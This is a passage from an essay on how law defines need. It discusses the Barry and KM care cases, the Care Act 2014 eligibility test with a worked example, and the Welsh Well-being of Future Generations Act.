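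Lord Lloyd's own standard was not very exact. He relied on the council's social services committee to say what civilised society expected, which gave the council some of the discretion he wanted to deny it. But he was right that the council's finances are a fact about the council rather than about Barry. Someone who knows about Barry's health and home can tell whether he is able to do his own laundry, even if they know nothing about the government grant.

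The majority has a better defence than the comparison with a shopper. Unlike a shopper, who saves money for himself by going without, a council that stops doing Barry's laundry can spend the money on somebody else's meals. The judges who first heard the case said that the council should assess each person's needs in the context of the needs of others. This is an impartial reason for cutting his help. But telling Barry that he no longer needs clean sheets would be less honest than telling him that he does need them but other people need the money more.

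Lord Nicholls thought the courts would protect disabled people from councils that set their criteria unreasonably. Judges in a later case, *In re T (A Minor)*, called this "a very doubtful form of protection", because a court would have very little control over what had become a mere discretion.

### Separating the need from the duty to meet it

The UK Supreme Court, which had by then replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, returned to the problem in *R (on the application of KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012). KM was a man of 26, born without eyes, who played the piano, clarinet and drums and needed help with much of daily life. The council offered him about £85,000 a year to pay for care, and he asked for £120,000. He lost, but Lord Wilson set out the questions that a council had to ask in such cases:

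1. What does the disabled person need?
2. Is it necessary for the council to arrange services to meet those needs?
3. If so, which services, and how much of them?
4. If the person is to receive money instead, what would the services reasonably cost?

A council could consider its resources in answering the second question. Lord Wilson said there were arguable grounds for fearing that the judges in Barry had made a mistake if they had also allowed this for the first question. Lady Hale doubted that they had meant to allow it. These remarks did not bind later courts, because Cambridgeshire had not pleaded a shortage of money, but they suggest a way out of the circle. Government guidance already called everything a person needs "presenting needs" and the part that the council would meet "eligible needs". In these terms, Mr Barry had a presenting need for laundry that was no longer eligible.

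He would have been no better off, but he could have said truthfully that he had an unmet need, and voters and ministers could have decided whether to pay for it. The distinction also left each council free to decide how severe a need had to be to qualify for help. Lady Hale called it "unpalatable" that one person could get help while someone in another area with exactly the same needs did not.

### The present English test

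Parliament dealt with much of this difference in the *Care Act 2014*. Until April 2015, as Shelter's *Eligibility for Care Act 2014 support* explains, each council chose whether to help with critical, substantial, moderate or low needs. Since then every council in England has had to apply the same minimum test. Under *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015*, an adult's needs are eligible if they meet three conditions:

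1. They arise from or are related to a physical or mental impairment or illness.
2. Because of them, the adult is unable to achieve at least two outcomes on a list of ten.
3. This has, or will probably have, a significant effect on the adult's well-being.

The ten outcomes are eating properly, keeping clean, managing toilet needs, being suitably dressed, using the home safely, keeping the home habitable, having family or other personal relationships, taking part in work, training, education or volunteering, using local services such as public transport, and looking after any child for whom the adult is responsible. A person counts as unable to achieve an outcome if they need help with it, or if they can manage alone only with significant pain, distress or anxiety, with danger to themselves or others, or by taking significantly longer than normally expected.

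The Act defines well-being by nine aspects of a person's life: dignity; health; protection from abuse and neglect; control over daily life; participation in work, education or recreation; social and economic well-being; personal relationships; suitable accommodation; and the person's contribution to society. A council does not have to combine these into a single number like the one the Treasury uses when it values life satisfaction.

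Suppose that Nora, who has severe arthritis, applies for help. She cooks, keeps her flat tidy and can catch a bus. She can also wash and dress without help, but washing causes her significant pain and dressing takes her 50 minutes. Her needs arise from an illness, so she meets the first condition. Because of the pain and the time, washing and dressing both count as outcomes she cannot achieve, so she meets the second. She now washes so seldom that she is ashamed to see her friends. That affects her dignity and her relationships, and the council would probably accept that the impact is significant. It would then have a duty to meet her eligible needs.

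If Nora could dress in ten minutes, she would fail the test, however much washing hurt her. According to Community Care, a magazine for social workers, the government chose the number two after researchers at the London School of Economics tried three versions of the threshold with 27 councils on 1,865 cases. Requiring two outcomes came closest to what councils were already doing, so the number comes from existing practice rather than a theory of need. Those councils had been allowed to take their resources into account, so the national test probably still reflects what they could afford. But a council whose grant falls can no longer respond by raising the threshold.

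It does have some room to interpret "significant", which Shelter notes the law does not define. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether Nora's embarrassment is enough.

Carers can also qualify, and a single difficulty may be enough. The woman who kept postponing a hospital test while she nursed her father would probably qualify if his care was necessary, providing it put her health at risk, and this significantly affected her well-being. The council would not have to decide whether she owed it to herself to have the test.

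### Who should assess a need?

Lord Coleridge and Lord Denning worried about people who exaggerate their own needs, and Lord Lloyd about a council that understates other people's. The obvious remedy is an assessor who gains nothing from either answer. English care law provides this only in part, because Nora's assessor works for the council that would pay for her help. However, CASCAIDr's *National Minimum Eligibility Criteria since the Care Act* (2024) explains that the council must give her a written record of its decision and the reasons for it, whether or not she qualifies. If the record states that she can dress herself but leaves out the 50 minutes, she can challenge that omission.

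She can take the challenge to court, but the judges will not normally reassess her needs. In KM's case, Lord Wilson said that judges should look closely at decisions with such serious effects on people's lives, while respecting the difference between a council's job and a court's. He found that Cambridgeshire had explained its offer badly, but he refused to cancel it because the council had since produced enough evidence to leave no real doubt that the offer was lawful.

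An independent assessor can correct for bias only in how a test is applied, because the people who drafted the test have already decided whose needs it covers. Even an impartial social worker in England could not find Nora eligible if her only trouble were poverty, since the first condition requires an impairment or illness.

### A duty to everyone in Wales, including the unborn

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* comes closer to Dewey's language than any English statute on care. Public bodies in Wales, including ministers, councils and health boards, must try to meet "the needs of the present" in a way that leaves later generations able to meet theirs. Each body must publish objectives designed to maximise its contribution to seven goals, and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. The goals are a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal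 and globally responsible, and that has cohesive communities and a vibrant culture with a thriving Welsh language.

This standard covers people who do not exist yet, so no exclusive claim could meet it. But the Act does not define "needs", and it describes its goals broadly. Cohesive communities, for example, are "attractive, viable, safe and well-connected". If a council wants to close a village school, its opponents can appeal to the goal of cohesive communities, and the council can reply that a larger school will help produce the well-educated population that is part of a prosperous Wales.

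Campaigners went to court over a school closure at Cymer Afan in Neath Port Talbot. BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'* reports that Mrs Justice Lambert dismissed the case. She held that the Act imposed at most a "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" duty, which applied to a class of people rather than to individuals, and that judicial review was not the right way to enforce it. She added that the closure did not conflict with the council's own well-being objectives. Each council writes its own objectives, so it has some control over the standard it must meet.

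The legal scholars Stokes and Smyth (2024) argue in *Hope-Bearing Legislation* that the Act has notable legal and other qualities that critics overlook by asking only whether a court can enforce it. Smyth also told a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that judges might enforce some of the Act's procedural duties, such as the duty to take account of long-term needs and to involve people in decisions. If so, a court could presumably require a council to consider the village's future before closing the school, but not to keep the school open.

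Recent reviews have mostly found enforcement weak. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales called for a fresh look at how public bodies assess their performance under the Act, noting that these bodies did not have to use the national indicators to monitor their progress. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) reports repeated complaints about the Act's "lack of teeth". The Future Generations Commissioner, whose job is to promote the Act, can investigate a public body and make recommendations, which the body must respond to but need not follow. The Welsh minister responsible told the committee that giving individuals no legally enforceable rights was an "intentional policy choice".

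The committee recommended that the next Welsh government strengthen accountability and consider letting the Commissioner bring legal challenges. It did not want to go much further. Witnesses had warned it about Israel, where a commissioner for future generations could delay legislation and the post ended after a single term. The Welsh Commissioner, Derek Walker, has since made more use of his existing powers. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* reports that he announced a formal review of energy policy. In *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), his office said he would ask the new government for an updated response to his earlier recommendations by 1 November 2026.

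If future generations had a right to sue, someone could speak for them in court, but the judge would still have to decide how many of their needs justify closing a school today.

### What makes a standard precise

| Standard | List | Threshold | Who applies it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity as a defence to murder | None | No need is great enough, except in self-defence | A court |
| The 1970 Act after Barry's case | Eight kinds of service | Each council sets its own, partly by its resources | The council |
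| The Care Act test | Ten outcomes | Two outcomes and a significant impact on well-being | The council, with written reasons |
| The Welsh Act | Seven goals | None | Each public body |

A list alone does not make a standard precise. The 1970 Act had a list, as the Welsh Act does, and it included meals, telephones and holidays, but Barry and the council still disagreed about whether he needed his laundry done. The Care Act test is more precise mainly because it adds a number and defines what counts as being unable to do something. Two assessors applying it would usually reach the same verdict on Nora, even if they disagreed about tram strikes or how much the state should spend on care.

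The Care Act also gives councils a general duty to promote individual well-being. Tower Hamlets Council's *Care Act Principles* classes this as a "target duty", the same term that Mrs Justice Lambert used for the Welsh duty. A target duty sets a general aim and does not normally give an individual a right to a service. Nora's right to help comes from the eligibility test, which covers much less than the well-being duty.

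The rule in Dudley's case is exact for a different reason. Except in self-defence, no amount of need justifies killing an innocent person, so nobody has to measure the need. Such a rule would work poorly for deciding who gets meals on wheels, because someone has to compare people's needs. Precise criteria can also be unfair there, since a person with two moderate difficulties may qualify for help while someone with one severe difficulty does not.

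### Does a verdict settle what is right?

Eight judges heard the two appeals in Barry's case, and they split evenly on whether the council could consider its resources in deciding what it had to provide for him. Barry won by two to one in the Court of Appeal but lost by three to two in the House of Lords. Because the House of Lords was the higher court, its decision settled the law, but it is hard to believe that it settled what the council morally owed him. Lord Lloyd, who thought the decision wrong, accepted its authority and said that the solution lay with the government.

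Lord Coleridge said that law and morality are not the same, though he thought it would be fatal to separate them completely. He clearly believed that Dudley and Stephens had done wrong as well as broken the law. But he supported this with the examples of soldiers and of Christ, which would not persuade an egoist, who thinks that only their own needs count. His objection about who judges the necessity would not persuade an egoist either, because an egoist can agree that other people should not trust an egoist's verdict.

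Still, the choice of who decides has some moral importance. Most people would rather let a fair assessor judge their needs than live among neighbours who each judge their own, so they have a reason to accept some decisions that go against them. That reason is stronger if the assessor is independent and explains the decision, and weaker if the rules left out the people they affect.

None of these laws would help a conductor who says "I need my wage". The need does not come from an illness, so the Care Act test does not cover it, and the Welsh Act gives individuals no claim. But the conductors could use the same method by agreeing before the strike on a list of hardships and a threshold, and asking someone outside the depot to decide who may go on working. Then neither the conductor nor the organiser would be judging a case in which they had money at stake. However, the conductors would have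 written the rules, and unless they also asked the passengers, even an impartial assessor would have no reason to count the passengers' needs.
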